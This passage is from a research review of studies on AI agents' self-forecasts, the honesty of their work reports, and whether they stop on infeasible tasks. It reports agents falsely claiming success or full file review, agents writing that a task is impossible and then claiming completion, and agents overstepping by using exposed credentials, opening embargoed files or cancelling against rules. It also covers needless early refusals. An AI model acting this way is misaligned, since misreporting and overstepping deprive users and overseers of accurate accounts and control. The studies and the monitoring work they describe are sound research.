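The same explanation implies that early estimates should be better when an agent can't change direction as easily. Li and colleagues tested this on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks in which early actions alter files and constrain later ones. Halfway through, the AUROC was 0.72 for GLM-4.7, 0.78 for Qwen3.5-122B and 0.66 for Qwen3.5-27B. At the end, it was 0.79, 0.87 and 0.85, respectively. The agents did change direction less often than on one of the web collections.

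These figures are much better than those Kaddour and colleagues obtained from stronger models. The last page an agent opens in a web search often confirms the answer or fails to, and a command usually prints a result or an error. A patch that nobody has run offers no comparable evidence. The agents in Li's experiment also had the full record of their own work, so judges that did the work again did better than judges that only read the result.

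### Forecasts by newer models

Newer models still overestimate their chance of success. *Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, October 2026) compared two small models that can run on a consumer device with the much larger GLM-5.2. Each model saw only the text of a terminal task and estimated its chance of success five times. The researchers compared the average estimate with the model's success rate over up to 32 attempts. The results below are for TBLite, a set of 100 tasks. Each forecast is the published success rate plus the published overconfidence figure.

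| Model | Average forecast | Success rate | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 86% | 73% | 13 points |
| Tmax-9B | 77% | 55% | 22 points |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 80% | 42% | 38 points |

On the harder Terminal-Bench 2.1, overconfidence was two to three points higher for each model. Suvarna and colleagues conclude that small models are worse at anticipating their own success. But the forecasts on TBLite differ by only nine points, while the success rates differ by 31. GLM-5.2 may look better calibrated mostly because it succeeds more often, which makes optimistic forecasts more accurate. Its Brier score of 0.21 was far better than the small models' 0.30 to 0.40, but always forecasting 73% would have scored about 0.20.

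Two models can make the same forecast for a task even when their success rates are very different. On a task about authentication over a network connection, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B both forecast an 88% chance of success. GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts, and Qwen3.5-9B succeeded in none.

A very strong model's forecasts can be even further off when the tasks are harder. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose open conjectures in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics, that it rated itself at least 50% likely to settle. In August 2026 it gave a probability for each, then worked on them until September. Of the 87 problems that were clearly stated and still open, it settled nine, or 10%, with proofs that the researchers ran through the Lean proof checker. Its average forecast had been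 62%.

The model's forecasts were much better at ranking the problems than at estimating its chance of success on each. The AUROC was 0.71, and the model settled four of the 17 problems to which it had given at least a 75% chance of success, against five of the other 70. With only nine successes, a standard approximation puts the 95% interval for that AUROC at roughly 0.5 to 0.9. The result still supports the view that forecasts are more useful for choosing among tasks than for predicting how many will succeed. When the model's forecast was wrong, it had often mistaken a plausible first step for most of a proof. An attractive idea can therefore mislead a forecaster much as a tidy patch misleads a reviewer.

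More information doesn't necessarily make this kind of forecast more accurate. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) reports a related experiment from October in which Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol predicted how long they would take to rebuild a program. Giving them the program's documentation, and then a chance to try the program, didn't consistently reduce either model's error. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the extra information only made the predicted times longer.

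### Reviews by newer models

None of these later experiments repeats Kaddour's full comparison, but three from November 2026 examine one part of it, the review of a finished patch. In Cuadron and Gupta's *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), models accepted or rejected finished code without knowing who had written it. The team's follow-up tests used GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5 and three others. The verdicts were right 53% of the time.

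In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) let the reviewer write and run its own tests, which Kaddour and colleagues had forbidden. Three Claude 5.5 models each reviewed 90 patches to Django, a web framework, at low, medium and high effort. All 90 had passed the benchmark's tests, but stricter tests and a manual check showed that 55 were wrong. Claude Opus 5.5 accepted 67% of the wrong patches at low effort and 45% at high effort. Its reviews cost about nine cents each on average.

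Across all nine combinations of model and effort, the reviewers accepted 59% of the wrong patches and rejected 9% of the correct ones. Extra effort therefore helped, as the bug-finding prompt had, but the reviewers were still heavily biased towards approval. The test was unusually hard, since the faults that a project's tests miss are the ones a reviewer is most likely to miss too. It may also have been slightly unfair, because for 32 of the 55 wrong patches the request may not have required the behaviour that the stricter tests checked.

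Judging an attempt by reading it can work much better when the reviewer knows what to look for. *Blind Spots* gives an example of a review that went badly without such guidance. Qwen3.5-9B forecast an 18% chance of success on a task that it then solved once in 32 attempts, but when it reviewed the logs of those attempts, it rated 31 of them as successes. *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026) gives the judge a list of project-specific criteria and has it score patches without running them. On the 400 tasks from SWE-bench Verified that some systems had solved and others had not, the average within-task AUROC was 0.83 (95% interval 0.81 to 0.85).

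A forecast would score exactly 0.5 on that measure. Even if forecasts identify hard tasks as well as reviews do, only a judge that sees the work can choose between two patches for the same task. Suvarna and colleagues found that seeing the work also helps in terminal tasks. When GLM-5.2 picked one of 32 finished attempts by Qwen3.5-9B at each TBLite task, its pick was correct 65% of the time, compared with 42% for a random choice.

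The rubrics may have worked partly because the model that wrote them already knew what a correct patch looked like, since it was trained after the tasks and their official solutions had become public. The within-task AUROC was 0.87 for correct patches that resembled the official solution and 0.76 for those written differently. Even 0.76 is well above chance, and a forecast made before any attempt cannot distinguish between attempts at the same task.

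## Do agents admit failure once the work is done?

In the previous section's experiments, agents and judges had to give a probability. A person who delegates work usually gets a closing message instead, and has to use it to decide whether to accept the result.

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) compared agents' closing messages with the outcomes of simulated customer-service conversations, in which a program checks the final state of the company's systems. The agents had failed in 1,730 conversations. In 616 of these (36%), they told the customer the job was done, for example that a refund was on its way. In 753 (44%), they admitted they couldn't do it, handed the customer to a person or asked whether to go ahead. The rest were ambiguous. The share of failures that agents presented as successes ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking.

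A false message about a refund can have three causes. The agent may have failed to check, sending the request without looking at the reply. It may have misjudged the result by mistaking an old refund in the account for the new one. Or it may have misreported the result, claiming success even though its log recorded that the system rejected the refund. Failure to check calls for a test, misjudgement calls for a better judge, and misreporting calls for someone to compare the message with the log. Misreporting needn't be a lie, and an agent can also carry out a task and then claim to have refused. Advani's comparison can't separate these causes, because the refund is missing from the database in all three cases.

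### Claims to have read every file

To isolate misreporting, researchers need a claim they can check against the agent's log. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, September 2026) used agents' claims to have read files. It covered five review tasks, including a security audit of 100 code files, a check of 240 mathematical proofs and a planning brief based on 519 documents. The prompts asked the agents to explain how they had scoped their review.

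Before the runs, software listed every line of text that occurs in only one file. A file counted as touched if at least one of these lines appeared in the output of the agent's tools, even if the agent read nothing else in it. Because agents describe their reviews in prose, a language model compared the final message and any saved report with the list of untouched files. It recorded an overclaim only if the agent explicitly claimed to have read files in full, had not touched at least one of them, and gave no qualification that excused the gap. The researchers had the model judge each incomplete run eight times, which tests its consistency but not its accuracy, and it gave the same verdict every time for 91% of these runs.

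The test covered eight proprietary models from the Claude, GPT, Grok and Gemini families and four open-weight ones, in 1,140 runs. Agents left at least one file untouched in 774 runs (67.9%). They claimed a complete review in 52.8% of those runs, did not mention the gap in 27.5%, and admitted it in only 19.6%. Smyth and colleagues call the first two groups misleading. The misleading share ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna.

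In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 opened one of the 240 proofs but reported that it had read all 240 in full. In another run of the same task, Claude Opus 5 reported reading 74 proofs line by line and described the unread ones as the main gap in its review.

Smyth and colleagues also told six of the models either to do everything alone or to hand part of the work to other agents, called subagents. Using subagents cut the number of incomplete reviews from 342 to 195 out of 600, and the share of all runs with an explicit overclaim from 34.5% to 16.3%. But the share of incomplete reviews that were misleading rose from 80.7% to 93.8%. More capable models in the same family were no more candid about incomplete reviews.

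When a main agent uses subagents, its false claim may have started with a subagent that skipped files and reported reading them. The main agent may then have passed this on without checking. The benchmark combines what all the agents in a run read, so its results don't show which agent was at fault.

Because the researchers planted defects in the files, they could roughly estimate how often agents misjudged what they had read. When the tools' output included every line needed to recognise a defect, agents reported it 83% of the time. In the other 17%, they either missed the defect or left it out. When the researchers gave a model one faulty proof on its own, it sometimes restated the faulty step in its correct textbook form and then certified that it had checked every line.

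Agents that overclaimed missed 58% of the planted defects, compared with 32% for agents that touched every file, so a user who trusted the false claims would have missed real problems. These rates don't necessarily apply to agents' work in general. The researchers chose large, scattered collections of files because simpler ones didn't reliably produce overclaiming, and they developed the tasks mainly by testing them on Claude Opus.

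### Reports from real coding sessions

False reports are also a problem outside benchmarks. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) searched 20,574 real coding sessions for places where the developer objected to something the agent had done. These objections became less common over time, but a growing share of them were about inaccurate self-reports.

In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (November 2026), Yang, He and colleagues started from 1,221 of Tang and colleagues' examples and reported on the cases in which a user had challenged a claim and the agent had then admitted or corrected it. Two of the researchers independently compared the claims with the records of the work. Of the 339 claims they could classify, 235 (69.3%) overstated the success of the task, 45 misdescribed an action, a number or the result of a check,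 42 gave a faulty technical explanation, and 28 credited information or work to the wrong source, file or version. A few claims fell into more than one group.

In one case, a user reported errors about missing database tables. The agent added code to create the tables and said this ensured they would exist in time. The user restarted the server and got the same errors. The new code called a routine that threw away every database command, because each block of commands began with a comment. The agent had changed the code but had not checked whether the change worked.

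Other cases look more like misjudgement or misreporting. One agent reported that a new version was "deployed and healthy" based on a health check that belonged to the previous version. Another reported that the number of pending to-do files had risen from 6 to 14, although its directory listing showed 10.

Yang and colleagues sort claims by how they depart from the record. The same kind of departure can have different causes, so the 69.3% can't be divided between agents that didn't check and agents that misjudged. That figure is also a share of only the false or unsupported claims that users noticed and agents admitted, so it doesn't show how common such claims are. In a separate random sample of 435 reports, the researchers found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 (37.2%). They counted claims that go beyond the evidence as unfaithful, and some of those may have been true.

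They also built FaithDetector, which has GPT-6 Astra check each claim in a report against the record of the work that preceded it. It flagged 421 of 484 unfaithful claims (87%) and 42 of 1,872 faithful ones (2%), the only counts that fit the published percentages. When simply asked to find unfaithful claims, the same model flagged 289 unfaithful claims and 78 faithful ones. FaithDetector's results are good, although the detector and the researchers' labels may share some errors. One false alarm concerned a claim that an installation command had created a file. The researchers accepted this as the command's normal effect, but FaithDetector required evidence of the file itself.

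Some language models are too lenient for this job. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, analysed 5,851 sessions from the collection that Yang and colleagues used. They had a language model check the claims that simple text matching couldn't link to an action. When they coded 99 of its verdicts by hand, they found 63 unsupported claims, and the model had accepted 37 of the 63. They therefore drew no conclusion about how often the reports were false. They did find that the final reports mentioned only about one action in eleven, so even a truthful report omits most of the work.

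### A strong and a weak agent on the same tasks

*CURA* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026) compared what two agents claimed at the end of 361 tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark in which an agent operates a desktop computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard. The strong agent used the model qwen3.7-plus in three roles: a gate that looked for impossible tasks beforehand, a planner, and an executor that carried out the task. The weak agent was UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a small open-weight model. The results date from August 2026.

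| | Strong agent | Weak agent |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 290 (80.3%) | 113 (31.3%) |
| Claims of success | 331 | 214 |
| Claims that were correct | 267 (80.7%) | 96 (44.9%) |
| Declared failures | 0 | 142 |

The strong agent's claims of success were right more often because it solved more tasks. It solved 80.3% of tasks, and its claims were right 80.7% of the time, so a user who already knew its overall success rate would learn almost nothing from them. The weak agent's claims were more informative, because it had solved 45% of the tasks on which it claimed success and only about 11% of the others.

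Kumar and colleagues conclude that the more capable agent had lost its willingness to report trouble. But part of the contrast may arise because running out of steps is much easier to notice than having done a task wrong. The weak agent claimed success in 214 runs and reached the limit of 100 steps in 147, for a total of 361, so its 142 declared failures seem to come from runs that hit the limit. At least ten of those failures were on tasks it had solved.

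The strong agent's instructions may also have discouraged it from admitting failure. The executor had a command for declaring failure and never used it in about 9,100 calls. Its prompt included an instruction to use the command as soon as it thought a task was impossible, but also an instruction not to second-guess the gate, which screened tasks before the executor started. The gate had correctly refused 20 of the 27 impossible tasks. In four of the seven it let through, the executor wrote in its reasoning that the task was impossible, then claimed to have completed it. This is misreporting, since the agent's reasoning contradicts its claim, although the prompt partly encouraged it.

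In the other failures, it is harder to tell what the agent recognised. Before one false claim, the executor wrote that it had been going in circles. Such phrases appeared in 83% of its failed runs, but also in 45% of its successful ones, where the agent had got stuck and recovered. A long run was a better reason to doubt a claim. Claims made within ten steps were right 88% of the time, compared with 41% for claims made after more than fifty steps.

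### An alarm that ignores the report

CURA itself is an alarm that watches the run from outside and never asks the agent how it is doing. At each step, it combines six signals into a score $S_t$. They include how often the agent has recently written phrases such as "try again", how much text it produces, how unexpected the next screen is, and whether it keeps returning to the same screens. The score is high when these signals differ from those in successful runs in the direction that suggests trouble. The alarm adds up the scores in a way that lets it recover after a bad patch:

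$$W_t = \max(0,\ W_{t-1} + S_t - 0.5)$$

The total $W$ starts at zero, and the alarm sounds when it reaches a threshold, which is 16.97 in the main setting. If every step scored 2.5, the total would grow by 2 per step and set off the alarm at the ninth step. A step that scored −3 would lower the total by 3.5, but never below zero, so a long smooth stretch can't offset later trouble.

Kumar and colleagues describe the alarm as certified, but the certificate covers only false alarms. Like the conformal thresholds used for robots, it relies on successful runs set aside for calibration. The researchers try thresholds from the highest down. A threshold passes if a true false-alarm rate above the permitted limit would produce so few false alarms on these runs at most 5% of the time. They stop at the first threshold that fails and use the one before it. Certifying a 10% limit takes at least 29 successful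 runs, even if none of them sets off the alarm, because at a 10% rate the chance of no false alarms in 28 runs is $0.9^{28}$, which is still above 0.05. A conformal threshold needs only nine runs, but its guarantee holds on average over possible sets of calibration runs, while this method keeps the chance of drawing a set that yields a threshold over the limit to at most 5%.

| Permitted false-alarm rate | False alarms on successes | Failures detected | Median steps before the end |
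|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.4% | 28.2% | 42 |
| 10% | 6.6% | 42.3% | 31 |
| 20% | 15.9% | 60.6% | 19 |

At the 10% setting, the alarm caught 30 of the 71 failures and interrupted 19 of the 290 successes. False alarms averaged 5.6%, below the limit, on successful runs that the researchers had kept out of the calibration, and the alarm caught 41% of failures. A much simpler alarm that sounded after 40 steps caught 34% of the failures with about as many false alarms, so much of CURA's success comes from detecting that a run has gone on too long.

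The alarm works best when a failing run is long. It caught 17 of the 28 failures on tasks involving several applications, but only two of nine in the web browser and none of the five in the media player and the word processor. Many of the missed runs were short and looked normal until the agent wrongly claimed success. In one, the agent correctly carried out its plan for editing a document, but the plan rested on wrong assumptions about the required style, and nothing in the agent's behaviour revealed this misjudgement.

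The median warning of 31 steps is measured from the end of the run, so the agent could have overwritten a file long before the alarm. Alarms may still help rescue some tasks. Kumar and colleagues reran 70 of the failed tasks at the 20% setting, and whenever an alarm sounded, Claude Opus 5 advised the agent or made it plan again. The alarm sounded in 38 reruns, and 23 of the 70 tasks succeeded. Some of these might have succeeded on a second try anyway, and the researchers did not compare them with plain reruns. Stopping the agent at an alarm, with a threshold tuned to about 10% false alarms, saved 28% of the text it would have produced but lowered the share of solved tasks from 80.3% to 72.3%.

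As with the robot detectors, false alarms exceeded the limit when conditions changed. The rate tripled when the researchers gave the agent a stronger planner and kept the old threshold.

### Can anyone judge the work afterwards?

An agent can wrongly report success to a user even when its estimates of success distinguish solved tasks from failed ones. Suppose it puts its chance of success at 0.9 on every task it has solved and 0.6 on every task it has failed. Its estimates rank every solved task above every failed one, but if it reports success whenever the estimate is above 0.5, it will claim success every time. Li and colleagues' search agents were a little like this at the last step, when their estimates ranked attempts well but were still far too high. Smyth, Yang and Kumar and their colleagues didn't ask the agents for probabilities, so we can't tell from their results how good those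 estimates would have been.

Asking separately may also produce a more honest account. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) presents an early method for training models to report when they have broken instructions or taken shortcuts. eWeek's *OpenAI Unveils ‘Confessions’ Method to Make AI Models Honest* explains that the model first answers as usual and then writes a confession, which the training rewards only for honesty. In OpenAI's experiments, models failed to confess more often when they were confused than when they had misbehaved on purpose. Confessions are therefore promising for reducing misreporting but can't do much about misjudgement, because an agent won't report a mistake it doesn't know it made.

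An outside observer can also judge the work without using the agent's report. Kumar and colleagues estimated the risk of failure from the agent's behaviour at several points, on the tasks where its own claims were nearly worthless. The estimates became more accurate as the work went on, with an AUROC of 0.69 before the first action, 0.81 after 15 steps and 0.84 for the whole run. The amount of text the agent had produced alone gave an AUROC of 0.80.

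However, a confident message can fool an outside judge. Advani had five language models read the customer-service conversations, and none scored above 0.65 at telling false claims of success from true ones, even with the full task specification. The models tended to treat confident closing language as evidence that the work was done. A small classifier trained on word patterns reached 0.83 on new tasks. If it flagged a tenth of the conversations for human review, it would catch 72% of the false successes, and about half of its flags would be false alarms. But it depends heavily on the vocabulary of its training data. Classifiers trained on airline conversations and tested on retail ones, or the reverse, scored at most about 0.70.

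Advani also reports 0.95 for a classifier on AppWorld, a set of tasks with everyday apps. That figure is of limited use because the classifier had to separate failures that the agent called successes from failures that it admitted, and a user can do that by reading the agent's status message.

The best replacement for a report is a direct check of the result, like the proof checker that made the Lean agents' reports almost perfect. In Advani's telecom conversations, the simulated customer could check whether the phone worked instead of relying on the agent's word. Agents there falsely claimed success in only 3% of their failures, compared with 45% for airlines and 48% for shops. Telecom was the only area with this arrangement, so the difference may have other causes.

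## Can agents recognise in time that a task should not be carried out?

In the desktop experiment by Kumar and colleagues, the executor wrote that four tasks were impossible and then claimed to have completed them. It should have stopped as soon as it noticed they were impossible. Abstention means declining to act, or asking for clarification instead of carrying out the task. As with feasibility, the reason to abstain lies in the task, not in the agent's skill. The agent also has to stop before it wastes money or does something it can't undo.

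### Taking away a tool the task needs

To test this, researchers need many tasks that are certainly impossible. Cheng, Cai and colleagues generated them automatically in *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (May 2026), using a method called FeasiGen. They had three strong models attempt every task in four existing collections that limit the agent to a fixed list of tools, then removed the tools that every successful run had used. For example, if one run books a hotel with a search tool and a payment tool, and another uses those two plus a map, FeasiGen removes search and payment but leaves the map. The researchers kept only tasks that all three models had solved with some tools in common, which turned 2,327 original tasks into 1,036 infeasible ones.

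A task may still be possible without a tool that every successful run used. Two people therefore checked a sample of 283 tasks and confirmed that 268 (95%) were impossible. In eight of the other 15, a remaining tool could do the same job; for example, a search engine could replace a dictionary. In two, the request already contained the information the missing tool would have looked up.

Nine models then attempted the infeasible tasks. They were instructed to check first whether the available tools were enough and, if not, to reply only with "STOP" and what was missing. They were also forbidden to fill the gap from their own knowledge or with unrelated tools. Averaged over the four collections, the nine models still wrongly continued on a mean of 49% of the tasks, with rates from 23.5% (GPT-5.5) to 73.9% (Qwen3.5-9B). DeepSeek-V4-Pro had the highest average success rate on the original tasks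 but continued on 54.6% of the infeasible ones.

These rates include some fairly harmless behaviour, because a run counted as a continuation unless the final reply contained the stop signal or an equivalent phrase. The largest Qwen model, for example, sometimes suggested outside services to the user. It did this more often when it reasoned before answering, and its rate of wrong continuation was 44.7% with reasoning and 40.0% without. For two smaller Qwen models, reasoning lowered the rate by about 15 percentage points.

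### What a late stop costs

Cheng and colleagues also compared the number of tokens used in runs where the model stopped early and runs where it carried on. Tokens are the pieces of text that a model reads and writes, and providers usually charge for them.

| Model | Wrongly continued | Tokens per early stop | Tokens per continued run | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 23.5% | 1,300 | 6,000 | 4.5 |
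| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.3% | 1,700 | 3,900 | 2.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 54.6% | 3,000 | 8,800 | 2.9 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 73.9% | 1,800 | 8,900 | 5.0 |

The ratios for the other five models also lie between 2.3 and 5.0. Weighting the token count for each outcome by how often it occurs gives a rough average for an infeasible task. For GPT-5.5 this is 0.765 × 1,300 + 0.235 × 6,000, or about 2,400 tokens. For Qwen3.5-9B it is about 7,000 tokens, nearly four times what the model would use if it always stopped early.

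The ratios may not equal the true savings, because the tasks on which a model stopped may have been shorter anyway. The amounts are also small, since no run in the study took more than ten turns. An agent that works for hours before it gives up could waste far more.

The best results came from dividing the work between two models, a planner that works out the steps and an executor that carries them out. With Qwen3.5-122B as the planner and GPT-OSS-120B as the executor, the pair wrongly continued on 2.6% of tasks, while Qwen3.5-122B alone did so on 57.8%. The rate ranged from 2.6% to 19.6% across the eight pairs, and changing the planner made more difference than changing the executor. Cheng and colleagues suggest that this is because the planner has to list what a task requires before the executor calls any tools, which reveals whether a required tool is missing.

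This explanation is plausible, but they ran the pairs only on infeasible tasks, where a pair that refused everything would have scored 0%. The 2.6% therefore doesn't show that a separate planner can tell infeasible tasks from feasible ones.

### Correct answers to impossible tasks

Models answered some of the infeasible tasks correctly. Cheng and colleagues inspected 100 such cases, and in 91 the model had written a final answer without calling any of the required tools. They suspect that the models had memorised answers, because the original tasks are public and may have been in the training data. A model may also know what a word means without a dictionary tool, and the human check had found that a few tasks were still solvable.

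It isn't clear how common this was. The paper lists 223 correct answers for GPT-5.5, which is also the number of times it wrongly continued. The two numbers match for every other model too, yet the paper counts the same runs as failures when it calculates token costs.

An answer from memory broke the instructions even when it was right. This matters little when the task is to define a word, but a model can't know a customer's current bank balance from its training.

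### Two versions of the same task

A fair test has to include tasks that the agent should carry out. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, July 2026) contains 263 pairs of tasks in 42 simulated environments. The two versions in each pair differ in one detail, which gives the agent a reason to stop in one of them. In one pair, the agent has to confirm that a policy document is the approved 2024 version and write a briefing from it. In the version where it should stop, the file is marked 2024 but the official register lists 2025.

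An agent gets credit for a pair only if it carries out one version and declines or asks a question in the other. An agent that always acts or always refuses scores 0%, and one that chooses at random scores at most 25%. For tasks that change something, such as sending an email, a program checks whether the agent took the critical action, and a language model judges whether its final message was a refusal or a question. When the task is only to provide information, the language model alone judges the response.

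The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got both versions right in 59.5% of pairs, closely followed by Claude Opus 4.7 at 59.4%. The average was 45.7%. Agents correctly handled 80.6% of the tasks they should carry out, but only 59.1% of those they should decline. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right on more of the tasks to carry out than Claude Opus 4.7 (90.5% against 76.5%), but on fewer of those to decline (65.4% against 79.0%). Each model attempted each task once, so differences of a few points between models mean little.

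The agent could find the reason to stop in the request or the list of tools in 166 pairs, and only by using a tool in the other 97. Liu and colleagues found no evidence that the second group was harder (p = 0.89). Difficulty depended much more on the kind of problem.

| Kind of problem | Example | Both versions right |
|---|---|---|
| Missing or broken tool | The tool for checking a traveller's identity returns errors | 61% |
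| Consequences out of proportion | A request to archive one file ends with deleting every document | 46% |
| Missing, ambiguous or conflicting information | A request for economic data gives no year | 40% |
| Contradictory instructions | Book the same cabin class and a different one | 33% |

A broken tool returns an error message that is hard to miss, but to find a contradiction, an agent has to compare two parts of a request that each look normal. FeasiGen's missing tools belong to the easiest kind in this table, so its results probably don't show how well the same models would handle a contradictory request.

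Agents were no more careful when a mistake would change something. They correctly declined 58.5% of the tasks that involved making a change and 61.8% of those that only asked for information.

### Seeing the evidence and carrying on

For problems that appear only during the work, Liu and colleagues identified the first point in each run at which a tool's output showed the reason to stop. In 74% of the failed runs, the agent reached that point and carried on. In another 23% it never reached that point, usually because it hadn't looked far enough, and in 3% it took the critical action before reaching it.

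Liu and colleagues conclude that agents mostly fail to act on a problem they are aware of. The 74% figure is not enough to establish this, because an agent may receive evidence without recognising what it means. In one task, a location log placed a pedestrian at two points about 7 km apart within ten minutes. None of the models tested on the task questioned this. Some ran a tool that checked only the times, then reported that everything matched.

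Other cases fit their conclusion much better. GPT-5.4 opened a file marked confidential and embargoed, said that it was, and wrote the analysis anyway. In another task, the agent was allowed to cancel a trip only if a check of the traveller succeeded, but the checking tool was broken. GPT-5 tried the tool four times and refused to cancel, while GPT-5.5 got errors on all five of its tries and cancelled.

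A better judge of evidence might have recognised that the walk was impossible. It wouldn't have helped with the cancelled trip, because GPT-5.5 already had the rule and five error messages. Software that blocked the cancellation until the check succeeded would have prevented that mistake, whatever the agent concluded.

### Cancelling the flight first

In one task, the agent had to cancel a flight and book another, but the conditions for the new booking contradicted each other. Seven models cancelled the flight first and detected the contradiction only when they came to the new booking. They then told the user that they couldn't complete it, which was accurate, but the traveller had already lost the old seat and had no new one.

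The request contained all the evidence the agents needed, so they could have found the contradiction before their first action. Instead, they seem to have examined each part of the request only when they reached it. If the conditions were consistent but the next flight had no suitable seats, the agent couldn't learn this from the request alone. It could still look up the seats before cancelling anything, since a lookup changes nothing. In both cases, the last useful moment to stop is just before the cancellation, because stopping one step later saves some tokens but leaves the traveller without a flight.

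The most harmful kind of failure in the study, and also the rarest, was when the agent acted and then said that it had declined or needed clarification. This happened in 115 runs, or 2.6% of those in which the agent should have stopped. In 19.7% of those runs, the agent went ahead without any such message, and in 17.8% it took no critical action but didn't explain that anything was wrong. GPT-5.1 acted first and abstained afterwards in about 10% of its runs on tasks that involved a change.

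Luck can also prevent harm. Three models tried to send $5 million from a personal account when asked to, and the transfer failed only because the account held $4,825. Someone who checked the balance afterwards would see nothing wrong.

### Knowing, acting and holding to a judgement

OpenAI's investigation of a 2026 incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, found a similar failure to stop after recognising a problem. An agent acknowledged that using some exposed credentials might be unauthorised, but the activity continued. Chen and colleagues cite this case in their October 2026 study, which separately measures whether an agent recognises that a task is blocked, whether it acts accordingly, and whether it holds to a sound judgement when someone questions it.

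An agent running on GPT-5.5 identified the obstacle in 54 of 64 blocked command-line tasks but handled only 26 correctly. To count as correct, the agent had to avoid inventing a result, formally abandon the task and give the right reason. It may therefore have stopped on some of the other 28 tasks where it identified the obstacle, but without formally abandoning them or with the wrong reason.

The hardest obstacles were those that came to light only during the work. The researchers tuned the software around the agent, without retraining the model, to improve its results on both blocked and feasible tasks. On a slightly looser standard that didn't require the right reason, the tuned agent handled 44% of these late obstacles in command-line tasks and 24% in simulated shop tasks. For obstacles visible earlier, the figures were 65% to 97% in command-line tasks and 67% to 68% in shop tasks. Every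 version of the agent scored zero on 11 late obstacles in new shop tasks.

This seems to contradict Liu and colleagues, who found that timing didn't matter. The results probably differ because Liu and colleagues' late problems include broken tools, which agents noticed fairly well, while Chen and colleagues' late obstacles are hidden in the material, like the conflict over who owns an order. These obstacles resemble the conflicting records in Liu and colleagues' test, which were its hardest category, with agents getting 28% of pairs right. The 44% is also a rough figure, because there were only nine late obstacles among the 64 command-line tasks.

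To see whether agents stick to their judgements, the researchers asked them in neutral terms to reconsider. In the shop tasks, agents corrected 58% of their wrong judgements about feasibility and gave up only 2.5% of the right ones. That is a good result for one extra question, though some agents may have gathered more evidence before answering. On the command-line tasks, asking agents to reconsider corrected none of the runs in which they had failed to stop. The researchers applied a stricter standard there after the question than before it, so the two results aren't directly comparable.

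### Robots with impossible instructions

Some robots use a vision-language model to turn a camera image and an instruction into a list of actions. In *The Yes-Man Syndrome*, Yeke, Temirel and colleagues (2026) gave six such models 6,069 instructions that the models should have declined, based on 1,250 images of real scenes. Some instructions mentioned an object that wasn't there. Others were impossible, such as putting a keyboard inside a cup, or ambiguous, such as moving "that" over "there" with nothing to show what was meant.

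The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, declined 39.0% of the tasks that should not be carried out. Gemini Robotics ER 1.6, which Google designed for robots, declined 16.5%, and Qwen 3.5 27B declined 9.2%. Across the six models, agents declined 41.3% of the tasks in which the object was missing but 2.6% of those in which the instruction could refer to several objects.

The low figure for ambiguous objects looks worse than it is. If someone asks for a wooden block to be moved and there are several, picking one may be a reasonable guess. Yeke and colleagues also relied on another model to describe each image, so mistakes in those descriptions could mean that some instructions meant to be infeasible were actually feasible. But many of the plans were clearly wrong. GPT-5.4 sometimes invented an object to act on, or planned to squeeze or lift something to learn a property that the robot had no sensor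 to measure.

A planner can reply in words, but vision-language-action models output only movements, so they can decline only by stopping or doing something else. *ConflictVLA-Bench* (Hou, Wu and Chang, 2026) tested eight of these models in LIBERO, the simulated tasks used in several of the failure-detector studies. It kept the scene and the robot's starting position the same but changed the instructions so that they contradicted themselves, named absent objects, described the scene wrongly or asked for something physically impossible.

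The robots often carried out the original task even after the instruction had been changed. They completed it in 22.5% (OpenVLA) to 77.2% (π0.5) of these runs, compared with 78.7% to 99.0% across the eight models when the instruction was valid. When the instruction contradicted itself, π0.5 completed the original task 93.8% of the time, against 95.0% with the valid wording. It seems to have responded to the familiar scene and largely ignored the change in the instruction.

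Even when the robots failed to complete the original task, they usually hadn't declined it. Hou and colleagues took cases where a robot succeeded with the valid instruction but failed with the altered one, and compared how far the gripper moved towards the object in each run. If it moved 30 cm closer in the valid run and 21 cm closer in the altered one, the ratio is 0.7. The eight models averaged between 0.59 and 0.74, and their movements were only 13% to 37% weaker than in the valid runs. Many of these robots started towards the usual object and then missed it or went off course. Counting every failure as a refusal would therefore make them look much more cautious than they were.

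### When a robot has to search before it can refuse

An agent can also abstain too early. A robot asked to water the plant under the kitchen window can't tell from the hallway that there is no plant there. Su, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *VLN-NF* with simulated robots that navigate buildings. They took instructions to find an object in a certain room and changed the object named to a plausible one that the room didn't contain. They paired each altered instruction with the original, so the robot had to go to the room, search it and report whether the object was there.

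A run scores zero if the robot never reaches the room or gives the wrong answer. Otherwise its score is

$$C \cdot \frac{\ell}{\max(p, \ell)} \cdot \min\!\left(1, \frac{p}{\ell}\right),$$

where $C$ is the share of the room's objects that came into view, $p$ is the length of the robot's search and $\ell$ is the length of a reference search. Suppose a robot gives the right answer after seeing 80% of the objects. If its search was half as long as the reference, it scores 0.8 × 1 × 0.5, or 0.4. If its search was twice as long, it also scores 0.4.

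Su and colleagues' system, which finds the room with a trained network and then searches it using language and vision models, scored 6.1 out of 100. An existing trained navigator scored 4.2. The scores are low partly because the formula penalises both short and long searches, so a score of 6.1 doesn't mean that the robot gave the right answer only 6% of the time. Navigators trained with a "not found" option commonly used it before they had searched properly. When that answer was wrong, they had refused the task needlessly.

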